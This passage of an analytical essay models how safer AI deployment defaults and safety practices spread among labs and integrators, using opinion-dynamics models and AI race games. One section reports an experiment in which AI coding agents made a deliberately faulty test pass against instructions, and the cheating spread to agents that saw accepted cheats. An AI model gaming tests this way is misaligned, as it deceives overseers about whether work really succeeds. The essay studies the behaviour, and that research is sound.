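If a law binds only some firms, such as the labs in one country, those firms become fixed adopters. Other firms can ignore the law but may still copy the ones that follow it. The law's effect depends on which firms it covers, and it should spread first to the firms that watch those covered.

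If regulators enforce the law by inspecting firms at random, one-way noise describes the process better. In each round, an inspection makes a firm adopt the safer default with some probability, but the firm may later return to the older setting by copying another firm. Fotouhi and Rabbat (2012) show that an outside push on all members eventually converts everyone unless some members are permanently opposed. When the push is the only noise and everyone starts with the older setting, the average share still using it falls at the same rate on every network. If inspectors reach 5% of the 100 firms per round, the expected number still using the older setting falls below one after 92 rounds, or 23 years. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) reports a general bound of this kind, in which the time grows only with the logarithm of the number of firms.

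That result depends on firms copying after looking at just one other firm. In *A Phase Transition for Opinion Dynamics with Competing Biases* (Capannoli, Cruciani and colleagues, 2025), a member looks at two neighbours and adopts the new state only if both appear to have it. With probability p, an outside push makes a neighbour appear to have it, whatever its actual state. Above a critical value of p the whole network adopts quickly, but below it part of the network keeps the old state for a very long time. Adoption could therefore stall under weak enforcement if firms want more than one precedent before they switch.

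Third, the law may remove the older setting altogether, for instance by making suppliers delete it from their products. Firms that depend on those suppliers then all change at the deadline, whatever their neighbours do. If adoptions don't cluster around the deadline, that is evidence against only this possibility.

The table compares the three in the imaginary industry, where links are two-way and every firm starts on the older setting. The last column covers the case where five integrators never comply.

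| How the law enters the model | Average weighted share after 20 rounds | Long-run share among the other integrators, with five holdouts |
|---|---|---|
| One lab becomes a fixed adopter | 94% | 86% |
| Inspections reach 5% of firms per round | 63% | 66% |
| The older setting is removed | 100% | 100% |

Binding a single lab works better than inspecting about five firms per round, but inspections would work better if they were frequent enough or if integrators were less influenced by labs.

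If a government repeals the law after 20 rounds and firms then switch only by copying, the figures for that round are also the chances that the safer default ends up everywhere. If the law has removed the older setting from every firm, nobody is left to copy it from, so the safer default survives repeal. But if firms also switch unprompted at the 3% and 1% rates used earlier, adoption would fall from 100% towards 75% after repeal, covering half that drop in about 17 rounds.

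## When one example is not enough

If firms wait for a second or third adopter before they switch, a minority practice no longer has the fair chance it had when each firm copied a single other firm. The kinds of links between firms that help it spread are also different.

### Rules that need several adopters

Castellano, Muñoz and Pastor-Satorras (2009), in *The non-linear q-voter model*, let each member consult q randomly chosen neighbours instead of one. If all q have the same setting, the member takes it. If they disagree, the member switches anyway with probability ε, whichever setting it has. When a share x of its neighbours has the other setting, the chance that it switches on its turn is

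x^q + ε × [1 − x^q − (1 − x)^q].

With q = 1 this is x, as in plain copying. A member can draw the same neighbour twice here, though *Statistical Physics Of Opinion Formation* (2019) notes that some later versions forbid it. *Opinion Dynamics* describes a looser variant in which only a minimum number of the q neighbours must agree.

The *two-choices rule* is the case with q = 2 and ε = 0. A member looks at two neighbours, takes their setting if they agree, and otherwise keeps its own. In *Phase Transition of the 2-Choices Dynamics on Core-Periphery Networks*, Cruciani, Natale and colleagues (2018) study this rule with all members updating at the same time.

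Under a *threshold rule*, a member looks at all its neighbours and adopts once the number or share of adopters among them reaches a fixed level. In the basic version, nobody switches back.

The table gives the chance that a firm with 10 neighbours adopts the safer default on its turn, with ε = 0.

| Rule | 1 adopter | 2 adopters | 5 adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one neighbour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
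| Two-choices | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Two different neighbours must agree | 0 | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| At least 3 of 4 looks must agree | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.31 |
| Threshold of 2 neighbours | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold of 30% of neighbours | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With two adopters, the chance falls from one in five under copying to one in 25 under two-choices.

Under copying, a firm with one adopter among its ten neighbours has a 65% chance of adopting within ten turns, because it has a 10% chance each turn. With a threshold of 2, it never adopts while only one neighbour has, however often it looks. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) distinguish repeated exposure to one source from exposure to several. They call a practice that needs several sources a *complex contagion*, and one that needs a single source a *simple contagion*.

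### Why a minority shrinks

Suppose 20 of 100 fully connected firms use the safer default. Under copying, about 16 firms adopt it per round and about 16 drop it. Under two-choices, only about 3 adopt it and about 13 drop it, because a firm is much more likely to find two users of the older setting than two adopters.

For q = 2, Castellano and colleagues' formula for the average change in the share of adopters x per round is

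−(1 − 2ε) × x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

This is negative whenever x and ε are both below one half. At ε = 1/2, a firm that sees conflicting examples is equally likely to follow either, so the model reduces to plain copying and the penalty disappears.

We can also find the fixation probability exactly when the 100 firms update one at a time and ε = 0. With k adopters, the odds that the next change is a gain rather than a loss are k to 100 − k. Multiplying these odds gives binomial coefficients. Starting from k adopters, the chance that all 100 firms end up with the safer default equals the chance of getting fewer than k heads in 99 tosses of a fair coin.

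| Firms that start with the safer default | Copying | Two-choices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 0.00000002% |
| 40 | 40% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 60% | 97.8% |

A lone adopter has no realistic chance of spreading a safer default. But the same rule protects the default once a majority of developers have adopted it, since a few defectors can't get the others to abandon it.

The penalty also appears when labs ignore each other. Suppose one of the 4 labs in the imaginary industry uses the safer default, no lab ever switches, and integrators look only at labs. An integrator sees the safer lab on both looks with probability 1/16 and labs with the older setting on both looks with probability 9/16. In the long run, 10% of integrators use the safer default, compared with 25% under copying. If three of the labs use it, the share is 90% instead of 75%.

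### Long links and overlapping links

In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that news travels furthest through acquaintances, because they connect circles that otherwise have no contact. Centola and Macy accept this for information and disease, but show that acquaintances can fail to spread practices that people adopt only after seeing more than one example.

In a ring where each firm watches the two nearest firms on either side and has a threshold of 2, two adjacent adopters can start a chain. The next firm along watches both and adopts too, and so on around the ring. Replacing one of these short links with a link to a firm on the far side creates a shortcut under a one-contact rule, but under a threshold of 2 the distant firm sees only one adopter and does not adopt. A working shortcut needs three long links, two to the same distant firm and a third to a firm beside it. Replacing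 a short link with a long one can also break the chain around the ring.

Centola and Macy ran simulations on a grid of 40,000 members with 8 neighbours each. With a threshold of 1, a few random links greatly sped up the spread. With a threshold of 2, a few made no difference, a moderate number helped, and once about 10% of links were random, the practice stopped spreading. With a threshold of 3, it stopped spreading once about 3% of links were random. Each run reached either at least 99% of members or fewer than 1%.

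If integrators need to see two examples before they adopt, this changes which pairs of labs a safety organisation should persuade. Suppose two labs adopt, each has 48 integrators as customers, and each of the industry's 96 integrators watches exactly two labs. If the two labs have the same customers, 48 integrators see two adopters, but if they share no customers, no integrator does. Under copying, the expected number of integrators that adopt when each takes one turn is 48 in both cases.

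#### Hubs can be hard to convert

Hubs are easy to convert if the threshold is a number of neighbours, because they watch so many firms, but hard to convert if it is a share, because every neighbour that has not adopted counts against the change. Centola and Macy give the example of a well-connected manager who hears of an innovation early but adopts it late because most of the manager's contacts still do things the old way.

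In the imaginary industry of 4 labs and 96 integrators, with two-way links and a threshold of 2 neighbours, any two labs or any two integrators eventually convert everyone, but one lab and one integrator convert nobody because no other firm watches both. With a threshold of 30%, two labs are still enough, but it takes 29 integrators to convert the first lab, and 28 convert nobody. Under copying, either 28 or 29 integrators would have about a 15% chance of converting everyone.

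Prestige does not remove the problem by itself. Centola and Macy gave 5,000 of their 40,000 members the power to convert any neighbour alone, and reduced everyone else's influence to keep the average constant. The practice still needed several links to spread between neighbourhoods, because it now took more ordinary converts to persuade anyone.

#### An experiment with people

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the prediction on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each participant got a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies" and received a message whenever one joined a new health forum. Nobody outside the study could see or join the forum, so buddies were the only source of encouragement.

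Centola ran six trials, each with two networks of the same size, one in which a person's buddies were often each other's buddies and one in which the links were random. The networks had 98, 128 or 144 members, and each member had 6 or 8 buddies. Every trial started from a single member and ran for three weeks.

In the clustered networks, 54% of members joined on average, compared with 38% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to join after two messages than after one. A third message had a smaller effect, and further messages had no significant effect, though few people received that many.

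The random assignment makes this good evidence that overlapping links helped. It is weaker evidence for a strict threshold, because the first people to join in each network had only one buddy who could have prompted them. Joining a free forum is also much less risky than changing a product that customers depend on.

#### A little random adoption

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, object that real people sometimes adopt after one example, and that even a small chance of this can reverse the result. They compare two networks of n members with an average of four links each. One is the ring described above. The other keeps the links between adjacent members and replaces the rest with random long links. A member always adopts after two examples. After one example from an adjacent member, it adopts with probability q per round.

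On the plain ring, the practice needs about n/2 rounds to reach everyone. On the rewired ring, it first spreads slowly along the short links, through occasional adoptions by firms that have seen only one example. Once a long enough stretch of firms has adopted, two of their long links happen to reach the same distant firm, which adopts and starts a new stretch. Eckles and colleagues prove that reaching everyone then takes on the order of √n/q rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. For large n, this is faster than the plain ring if q is well above 1/√n.

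In their simulations with 1,000 members, where one-example adoption could happen along any link, adoption spread faster in the rewired network once q exceeded 0.0074. They also added random links to hundreds of real social networks, which shortened the time to spread more than adding links between members who already had a neighbour in common.

Partial rewiring can still slow the spread. Replacing far fewer than √n links had this effect because it left gaps in the ring and too few long links to make up for them.

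Centola and Macy had also tried random adoption below the threshold, and long links still slowed the spread or stopped it. The results seem to differ because their adopters could switch back, while those of Eckles and colleagues could not. If so, long links should help the spread of file formats more than that of filter thresholds, which are easier to reverse.

### When most firms watch each other

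Integrators may pay more attention to other integrators than to labs. Cruciani and colleagues study this kind of network under the two-choices rule, where a small, densely linked core starts with one setting and a large periphery starts with the other.

Suppose the core keeps the safer default and a share p of each outsider's links lead to the core. Let w be the chance that a single look by an outsider finds the older setting. Adoption among outsiders can hold steady short of full adoption only if as many adopt as drop the default, which gives

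2w² − (3 − p)w + 1 = 0.

This equation has a solution only if p is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. With 10% of links leading to the core, adoption among outsiders settles at 1.7%, and even at the limit it stays below 15%. Above the limit, no balance exists and nearly all outsiders adopt. Under plain copying there would be no such limit, and a core that never switches would eventually convert everyone.

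Cruciani and colleagues prove that above the limit, the core's setting takes over in a number of rounds that grows only with log n, where n is the number of outsiders. Below the limit, most outsiders keep the older setting for a number of rounds that grows faster than any fixed power of n. The proof requires members to have many links, and the takeover also requires the core to give outsiders very little attention.

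They then ran the rule 50 times on each of 70 real networks, including social, road and web networks. The boundary was higher in these networks, at about a third of the periphery's links leading to the core. Of the networks below it, 86% still had both settings at the end, and of those above it, 81% came close to agreement. They chose cores with about the same total degree as the periphery, so each side would have had an even chance under copying. Under two-choices, the core usually won when the network came close to agreement.

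#### What firms do with conflicting examples

A firm under the two-choices rule keeps its current setting if its two examples conflict. In the model of Capannoli and colleagues, in which outside pressure makes a neighbour appear to have the new state with probability p, a firm with conflicting examples goes back to the old one. The critical pressure is then

p = (√(1 − h) − (1 − h)) / h,

where h is the average of 1/(number of firms watched), with each firm weighted by its number of followers. If everyone watches many others, h is close to zero and the critical pressure is close to 50%. Under two-choices, 17.2% is enough. A regulator would therefore need almost three times as much pressure if firms treat doubt as a reason to return to the older setting.

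In one example with 10,000 members, each member watches 6 others and has 6 followers, and the critical pressure is 47.7%. If half the members instead have 10 followers and watch only 2 others, while the other half have 2 followers and watch 10, the critical pressure falls to 42.9%. A member that watches only two others often looks at the same one twice, so a single example can count as two. At a pressure of 45%, about 20% of members in the first network keep the old state for a long time, while in the second almost everyone soon adopts the new one.

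### Cheating among AI agents

The most detailed recent experimental study of imitation in AI concerns the spread of a harmful practice among agents, not of a safer default among firms. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. Agents could act honestly, by submitting code that failed or reporting the fault, or cheat by making the faulty test pass. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what the agents saw of their teammates' work.

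Vaid tested three OpenAI models, varying the number of cheats that a shared record showed as accepted. The table gives the share of agents that then cheated.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first example accounted for most of the effect. It would have had little effect if agents needed several examples, so cheating spread much more like a simple contagion than a complex one. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

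Disapproval weakened the effect but did not remove it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted. When agents saw one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated if there was no warning, 12 if there was one warning and 2 if there were two.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents were silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Cheating spread to 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, the opposite of Centola's result with people.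 This fits a rule in which one cheating neighbour is enough to spread cheating, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference between the two kinds of network.

These results are weak evidence about how firms choose defaults. About four fifths of the agents ran on the same model, while firms have different staff, customers and budgets. Each agent decided within a single session and had no revenue to lose. Agents also learned from the cheat how to pass a test they could not pass honestly, whereas most firms already know how to change a filter setting. The habit did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule on a second problem.

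The findings may apply more directly when coding agents choose settings themselves, for example by copying another agent's configuration file. Nobody seems to have tested whether a safer configuration would spread as readily as a cheat.

### Which safer defaults need several examples

Centola and Macy give four reasons why people may wait for several adopters, and three of them plausibly apply to firms. (The fourth, the spread of emotion in crowds, probably doesn't.)

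A practice may become more worthwhile as others adopt it. A new file format, for example, is much easier for a firm to adopt once its tools and partners can read it. The switch is also hard to reverse, which gives a firm another reason to wait. Later reports from developers who declined to switch formats could show how often this was the obstacle.

Firms may also doubt that a practice works. A small integrator can't easily check a lab's claim that its classifier catches more dangerous commands than human users do. A second lab with similar results would make the claim more credible. But a firm can check for itself that a file format has no way to run code, so it may need only one example to bring the format to its attention.

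The third reason is legitimacy. A bank can more easily defend a strict chatbot filter that blocks some harmless questions if other banks use one too. If its managers care about what most banks do, they will adopt the filter only after a certain share of other banks have, so large firms with many peers will be slow to adopt it.

Defaults that are easy to try, test and reverse seem to spread in the way closest to plain copying. A filter threshold can spread this way if a firm can try it on a sample of its own traffic and watch for complaints. A firm that would have to renegotiate contracts before using the same filter may need several precedents, so the adoption rule depends on the firm as well as the default.

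Adoption records could help distinguish the rules. If firms copy one neighbour at random, those with two adopters among ten neighbours should switch about twice as often as those with one. Under two-choices, they should switch about four times as often, and under a threshold of 2, the firms with one adopter should not switch at all. A researcher would have to compare firms with similar costs, because a mixture of firms that need one example and firms that need three can produce almost any curve in between.

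## Copying the more successful competitor in an AI race

In the copying rules so far, firms copy a neighbour regardless of how well it is doing. A lab that has just lost customers to a faster rival probably does take the rival's success into account. In the closest published models of safety choices among AI developers, developers race for a prize, and those that earn less tend to copy those that earn more. The voter model is a limiting case of these models, so we can check which of its results still hold when profits influence copying.

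### The race game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race between two developers. A safe developer takes precautions at a cost of c per step and needs W steps to finish. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and works v times as fast, so it finishes in W/v steps. The first to finish wins a prize B, which is split if they tie. During the race, the two developers together earn b per step from the market, shared in proportion to their speed.

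A developer that skips precautions faces two risks. At each step, customers find out with probability p_f, and the developer then earns nothing from that step. With probability p_r, a setback wipes out everything it has earned.

A developer's average market income per step, m, is then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | (1 − p_f) × b/(v + 1) + p_f × b − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − p_f) × vb/(v + 1) | (1 − p_f²) × b/2 |

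Adding the prize, spread over the steps it takes to win it, and the risk of a setback gives the full payoff:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | m + B/(2W) | m |
| Unsafe | (1 − p_r) × (m + vB/W) | (1 − p_r) × (m + vB/(2W)) |

Han and colleagues mostly use c = 1, b = 4, v = 1.5 and B = 10,000. In a short race of 100 steps, with p_f and p_r both at one half, the payoffs are:

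| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | 75.6 | 38.3 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma because each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones.

If the prize is much larger than the market income, two simple conditions describe when such a conflict arises. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if p_r is above 1 − 1/v. But imitation favours safety only if a safe developer also earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires p_r to be above 1 − 1/(3v). In between, when

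1 − 1/v < p_r < 1 − 1/(3v),

safety is best for both developers but imitation selects against it. For v = 1.5, this range runs from 33% to 78%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only up to about 67%. Above that, a developer does best by matching its rival, and safety loses because being the only safe developer costs so much.

Below 33%, Han and colleagues count unsafe development as the better outcome, but they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to customers or the public. They also tried spreading the setback across everyone in the race, and the boundaries for short races did not change.

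The range grows when more than two teams race, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones. Starting out safe and then copying the rival's previous move doesn't help in a short race either, because an unsafe rival is already ahead after the first step and keeps its lead.

In a long race, such as one with a million steps, the prize adds almost nothing per step, so market income and the chance of being found out decide the outcome. Imitation then mostly leads developers to choose safety, even in some low-risk cases where they would earn more if they all took the risk.

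The choices in the race game have larger consequences than most deployment defaults. A developer that always develops safely loses the race to any unsafe rival, while one that adopts a stricter content filter may lose only a few customers. The race game therefore models skipped safety testing better than it models filter thresholds.

### How payoffs enter the copying rule

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put this game on networks. Each developer races every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Then a randomly chosen developer looks at a randomly chosen neighbour, as in the voter model, but copies it only with probability

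1 / (1 + e^(β × (own payoff − neighbour's payoff))).

The Fermi rule is named after a physics formula of the same shape. Under this rule, a developer has a 50% chance of copying a neighbour with the same payoff and almost always copies one with a much higher payoff. The number β, called the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoffs affect the choice.

At β = 0, payoffs have no effect and the developer copies its neighbour on half of its turns. This is the voter model with half of the updates skipped, so the influence weights and fixation probabilities stay the same, but agreement takes twice as long on average. For 100 fully connected firms that start evenly split, the average time to agreement rises from 69 rounds to 139. In the imaginary industry of 4 labs and 96 integrators, it rises from about 11 rounds to about 21.

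The published simulations are far from this limit, because Cimpeanu and colleagues set β to 1. Suppose a safe and an unsafe developer each have two safe and two unsafe neighbours. With the short-race payoffs above, the safe developer earns 105.6 in total and the unsafe one earns 227.7. If the safe developer compares itself with the unsafe one, it is practically certain to copy it. In the reverse comparison, the chance of copying is about 1 in 10^53.

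A constant payoff gap multiplies the odds that the next change favours the side with the higher payoff by e^(β × gap). At β = 1, a gap of 0.049 is therefore enough to produce the 5% advantage used earlier for a safer default. For the gap in this example to produce only a 5% advantage, β would have to be about 0.0004.

Small differences in each comparison also add up as a strategy spreads to every developer. Han and colleagues used β = 0.1 and averaged a developer's payoff over its rivals. With the payoffs in the table and 100 fully connected developers, a lone safe developer's chance of converting the rest falls from 1 in 100 at β = 0 to about 1 in 10^133 at β = 0.1.

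Long races are less extreme because the payoffs are small. In one long race that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated, with p_r = 0.3 and p_f = 0.6, this time the safe developer would earn more, 6.1 against 3.2 for the unsafe one. The unsafe developer then copies the safe one 95% of the time and the reverse happens 5% of the time, which is still far from even.

So β = 1 means something different in the two races. Cimpeanu and colleagues chose it partly because it fits earlier laboratory experiments, but the meaning of a β value depends on the scale of the payoffs. An estimate from games with small stakes doesn't simply carry over to one where a typical payoff is 51. Nobody seems to have estimated β for AI firms.

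### Races on networks

Cimpeanu and colleagues compared four kinds of network:

| Network | Members | Links per member |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100 | 99 |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4 |
| Barabási–Albert | 1,000 | 4 on average, with hubs |
| Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin | 1,000 | 4 on average, with hubs and many triangles |

The two networks with hubs grow one member at a time. In the Barabási–Albert model, a newcomer is more likely to link to members that already have many links. In the other, a newcomer links to both ends of a randomly chosen link, so those two neighbours are also linked to each other. Both networks have a degree exponent of 3. For each kind, simulations ran 25 times on each of ten networks, for 10,000 rounds each time. Simulations on the other networks ran for 1,000 rounds. Every simulation began with a random mix of safe and unsafe developers.

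Placing developers on a lattice made almost no difference. A little safe development survived near the top of the range where safe development is best but selection does not favour it, and giving each developer eight neighbours instead of four changed little. Having only a few local rivals is evidently not enough to protect safe developers in this game.

Hubs made a large difference. In short races, they made safe development more common across almost the whole range of risks and speeds, and networks with many triangles did best. The range in which regulators would need to step in shrank but did not disappear. Hubs helped most when the risk of a setback was fairly high and did not help near the bottom of the range.

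In long races, hubs increased risk-taking. This raised developers' payoffs where the risk was low, but unsafe behaviour also spread somewhat into the region where safety was better for them. In these simulations, hubs mostly moved developers towards whichever behaviour gave the highest payoff when everyone adopted it, with some overshoot, so they don't promote safety as such.

#### Why hubs helped

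Copying alone can't explain this, because at β = 0, developers that start with a random half-and-half mix end up all safe half the time on each of these networks. Hubs have more influence under pure copying, but their influence doesn't favor either state.

To isolate the cause, Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, so that hubs no longer earned more just by running more races. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared, and the results looked much like those for lattices and fully connected networks.

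For example, suppose that under the short-race payoffs a safe hub has 50 neighbours, all safe, and a neighbour with two links becomes unsafe.

| Payoff | Safe hub | Unsafe neighbour | Result when one looks at the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added up over all races | 2,501 | 151 | The neighbour copies the hub |
| Average per race | 50 | 76 | The hub copies the neighbour |

When developers compare total payoffs, the small unsafe rival looks less successful than the hub, even though it does well in its own races. If they compare average payoffs per race instead, the rival looks more successful and the hub copies it.

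An unsafe hub also loses its advantage when its neighbours copy it. It earns 3,780 while its 50 neighbours are safe, so they copy it. Once they have all done so, it earns 1,913, less than the 2,550 of a safe hub with safe neighbours. If the unsafe hub then compares its payoff with that of such a safe hub, it switches to safe.

Whether this helps with real AI developers depends on what the links represent. Adding up payoffs treats every link as a separate race with its own prize. That could suit a company that competes in 50 product markets, but not a single race to build one decisive system, where a lab with 50 rivals can still win only one prize. It also matters whether rivals look at a competitor's total profit or its performance in each market.

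The game also assumes that developers race exactly the firms they copy. In the imaginary industry, integrators copy the labs whose models they buy but don't race them. The simulations therefore resemble competition between model developers more than the spread of defaults from labs to integrators.

#### Developers that always stay safe

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe, which turns them into fixed adopters. They chose these developers in order of how well connected they were, starting with the best connected.

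In a short race with a 50% risk of a setback, safety rose sharply across the network as the hubs were fixed. It rose less as members with a medium number of links were fixed next, and then levelled off. The sharp early rise did not appear when the same top 10% were fixed in reverse order, starting with the least connected. At a 10% risk, where unsafe development is beneficial in the model, fixing the hubs reduced unsafe development only gradually.

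In long races, when just the largest hub among 1,000 developers was permanently safe, the whole population usually ended up safe. This also happened where developers would have earned more by taking risks, so a regulator who misjudged the risk could suppress useful work with a single intervention.

Pure copying also predicts the long-race result, since one fixed adopter is enough to convert everyone eventually. By a rough estimate, a fixed hub in such a network would need hundreds of rounds to do so, even at the Fermi rule's half speed, and the simulations ran for 10,000. The result is therefore weaker support for targeting hubs than it appears, because either payoffs or copying could have produced it.

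Fully connected networks provide a better test. With 10 of 100 developers permanently safe, pure copying at half speed would convert the other 90 within about 60 rounds on average. In the simulations at β = 1, making a tenth of the population permanently safe had very little effect on the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that β would have to be much lower for an effect to appear. In a short race, almost no developer will copy a safe one that earns less than it does, so the permanently safe developers convert few others.

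This weakens the case for a safety organisation to seek a binding commitment from a single lab. Under pure copying, the lab only has to never switch back, but if rivals copy more successful competitors, it also has to stay visibly successful.

In simulations, Cimpeanu and colleagues fixed a randomly chosen tenth of the hubs as safe developers and gave them an extra payoff of 10 million, so that any neighbour that looked at them would copy them. Safety improved only slightly, because a neighbour that copied a subsidised hub received no subsidy itself and could soon switch back after looking at an unsafe developer that earned more.

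#### Changing the payoffs with sanctions and promises

Regulators or competitors could change the race through sanctions or rewards. In the model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of their own speed. If the sanction is strong enough to stop both developers completely, and the prize is large, imitation selects safety throughout the range where it previously failed to. But sanctions also deter risk-taking where it is beneficial in the model. Rewards that speed up other safe developers did not have this side effect.

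In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers can first agree to be safe, and only those that break the agreement face a sanction. The agreement takes effect only if both sides join. This arrangement produced more safety in the problem range than punishment alone, and developers that had promised nothing remained free to take risks. A regulator would not need to know in advance how risky a project is, but someone would still have to detect broken promises.

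Both models assume a fully connected population. Neither tests whether a promise from a hub would spread further than one from a small developer.

### An experiment on falling behind

These simulations rely on assumptions about how developers respond to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people respond when playing a similar game for money. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment.

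Each participant played a company racing one competitor. On every turn, each chose either Safe, which moved them forward by 1 unit, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5 units and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five turns and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The winner received 100 tokens, while a single turn paid at most 2.4. But the winner's risk of losing everything rose with the share of turns on which they had chosen Unsafe.

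The maximum probability of that loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Participants in the main analysis | Unsafe choices after the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. The groups with 60% and 90% risk behaved almost identically, differing by 0.03 standard deviations. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices in the race. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation.

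The two riskier groups were strikingly similar, given how much participants' choices affected their earnings. Two participants who always chose Safe would have earned 59 tokens each on average. Two who always chose Unsafe would have earned about 27 at the 60% risk and only 7 at the 90% risk. People evidently respond to payoffs much less sharply than the simulated developers do at β = 1.

#### What participants responded to

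Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in an exploratory analysis. The clearest was that participants tended to do what their competitor had just done. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the competitor played Unsafe as after the competitor played Safe. At the overall rate of Unsafe play, this corresponds to a chance of roughly 67% rather than 46%.

A participant who copied the competitor on every turn would show a difference of 100 percentage points. The observed difference of 21 points would fit participants who copied on about a fifth of their turns and chose independently on the rest. If so, participants do copy, but they choose independently far too often for a noisy voter model to stay near agreement.

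Even a fifth may be too high, because some pairs chose Unsafe more often than others, and this alone makes the two participants' choices look related. The preregistered analysis accounts for such differences. Its coefficient for the competitor's last move is 0.28, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), compared with 0.64 in the corresponding main analysis.

The evidence on falling behind is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both participants chose Safe on a turn, being one unit further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis excluded participants' first choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, however, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

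If participants do react to their position in the race, copying that ignores payoffs does not fully explain their choices, because a firm in the voter model copies others whether it is winning or losing. Their reaction to the competitor's last move is harder to interpret, since matching an Unsafe move could be imitation, retaliation or an attempt to avoid losing the prize. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing participants the choices of companies they are not racing. If participants copied those companies just as often, imitation would be the better explanation.

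#### A lower estimate of selection

Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a model with the Fermi rule to the results. Its members could always be safe, always be unsafe, or copy their competitor's last move after a first move that was either safe or unsafe. The best fit had β = 0.01 and a 5% rate of random strategy changes. In this fit, at a maximum risk of 60%, an always-safe member surrounded by always-unsafe members would copy one of them 55% of the time, compared with 50% in the voter limit.

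This small gap matters in a large population because it works like a selection advantage of about 24%. With 100 fully connected members, the advantage multiplied by the population size is about 24, so selection would outweigh chance if members changed strategy only by copying.

The estimate is also only a loose guide to imitation. Each participant met a single competitor and never saw how other pairs were doing, so nobody could copy a more successful participant from another pair. The fit shows that a noisy population can reproduce the average behaviour of the three groups. Measuring β directly would require records of firms that saw how well different competitors did and then changed their own practice or chose not to.

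### Linking a costly practice to an easy one

Firms copy each other on many decisions at once, only some of which are dilemmas. A lab may have to decide whether to share details of an attack, which takes staff time and mostly helps its rivals, while also choosing between file formats, one of which is simply better. Bhaumik and Masuda (2026) study how two such choices affect each other in *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks*. Their model is general and was not built for AI developers.

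Every member belongs to two networks. In the first, it may cooperate, which lowers its payoff by c and gives its neighbours a benefit b. In the second, it holds one of two opinions, with a payoff of r for the new opinion and 1 for the old one. The second network on its own is a voter model with a constant advantage. Each member's payoffs from the two networks are added together, and members with a higher total are more likely to be copied in both.

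Bhaumik and Masuda assume that payoffs affect copying only very slightly, the opposite extreme from the race simulations. Each network therefore behaves almost like a voter model, and they calculate a small correction to it. They count cooperation as favoured if a single cooperator's fixation probability is higher than under pure copying. The result gives the direction of the effect, but a favoured practice may still be very unlikely to take over.

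Cooperation is favoured when b/c exceeds a threshold that depends on both networks. For a ring of 10 members without the second network, the threshold is 2.67. Linking it to a second ring where the new opinion has twice the payoff of the old one lowers the threshold by about 4%, to 2.57. Lowering it to 1.74 would require the new opinion to have nearly 11 times the payoff of the old one.

The direction of the effect depends on the networks and the starting positions. Bhaumik and Masuda checked all 2.8 million distinct combinations of two six-member networks and starting positions. Only 17% could favour cooperation. Among these, a more attractive new opinion made cooperation harder in 63% of cases and easier in 37%. Larger random networks were much more likely to favour cooperation if they did not have too many links.

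On a real network of 71 law partners, the benefit had to be 52 times the cost before cooperation was favoured. A more attractive opinion in the second network lowered that threshold. In simulations, the theory was accurate when payoffs weakly affected copying, but its thresholds were considerably off when the effect was ten times stronger.

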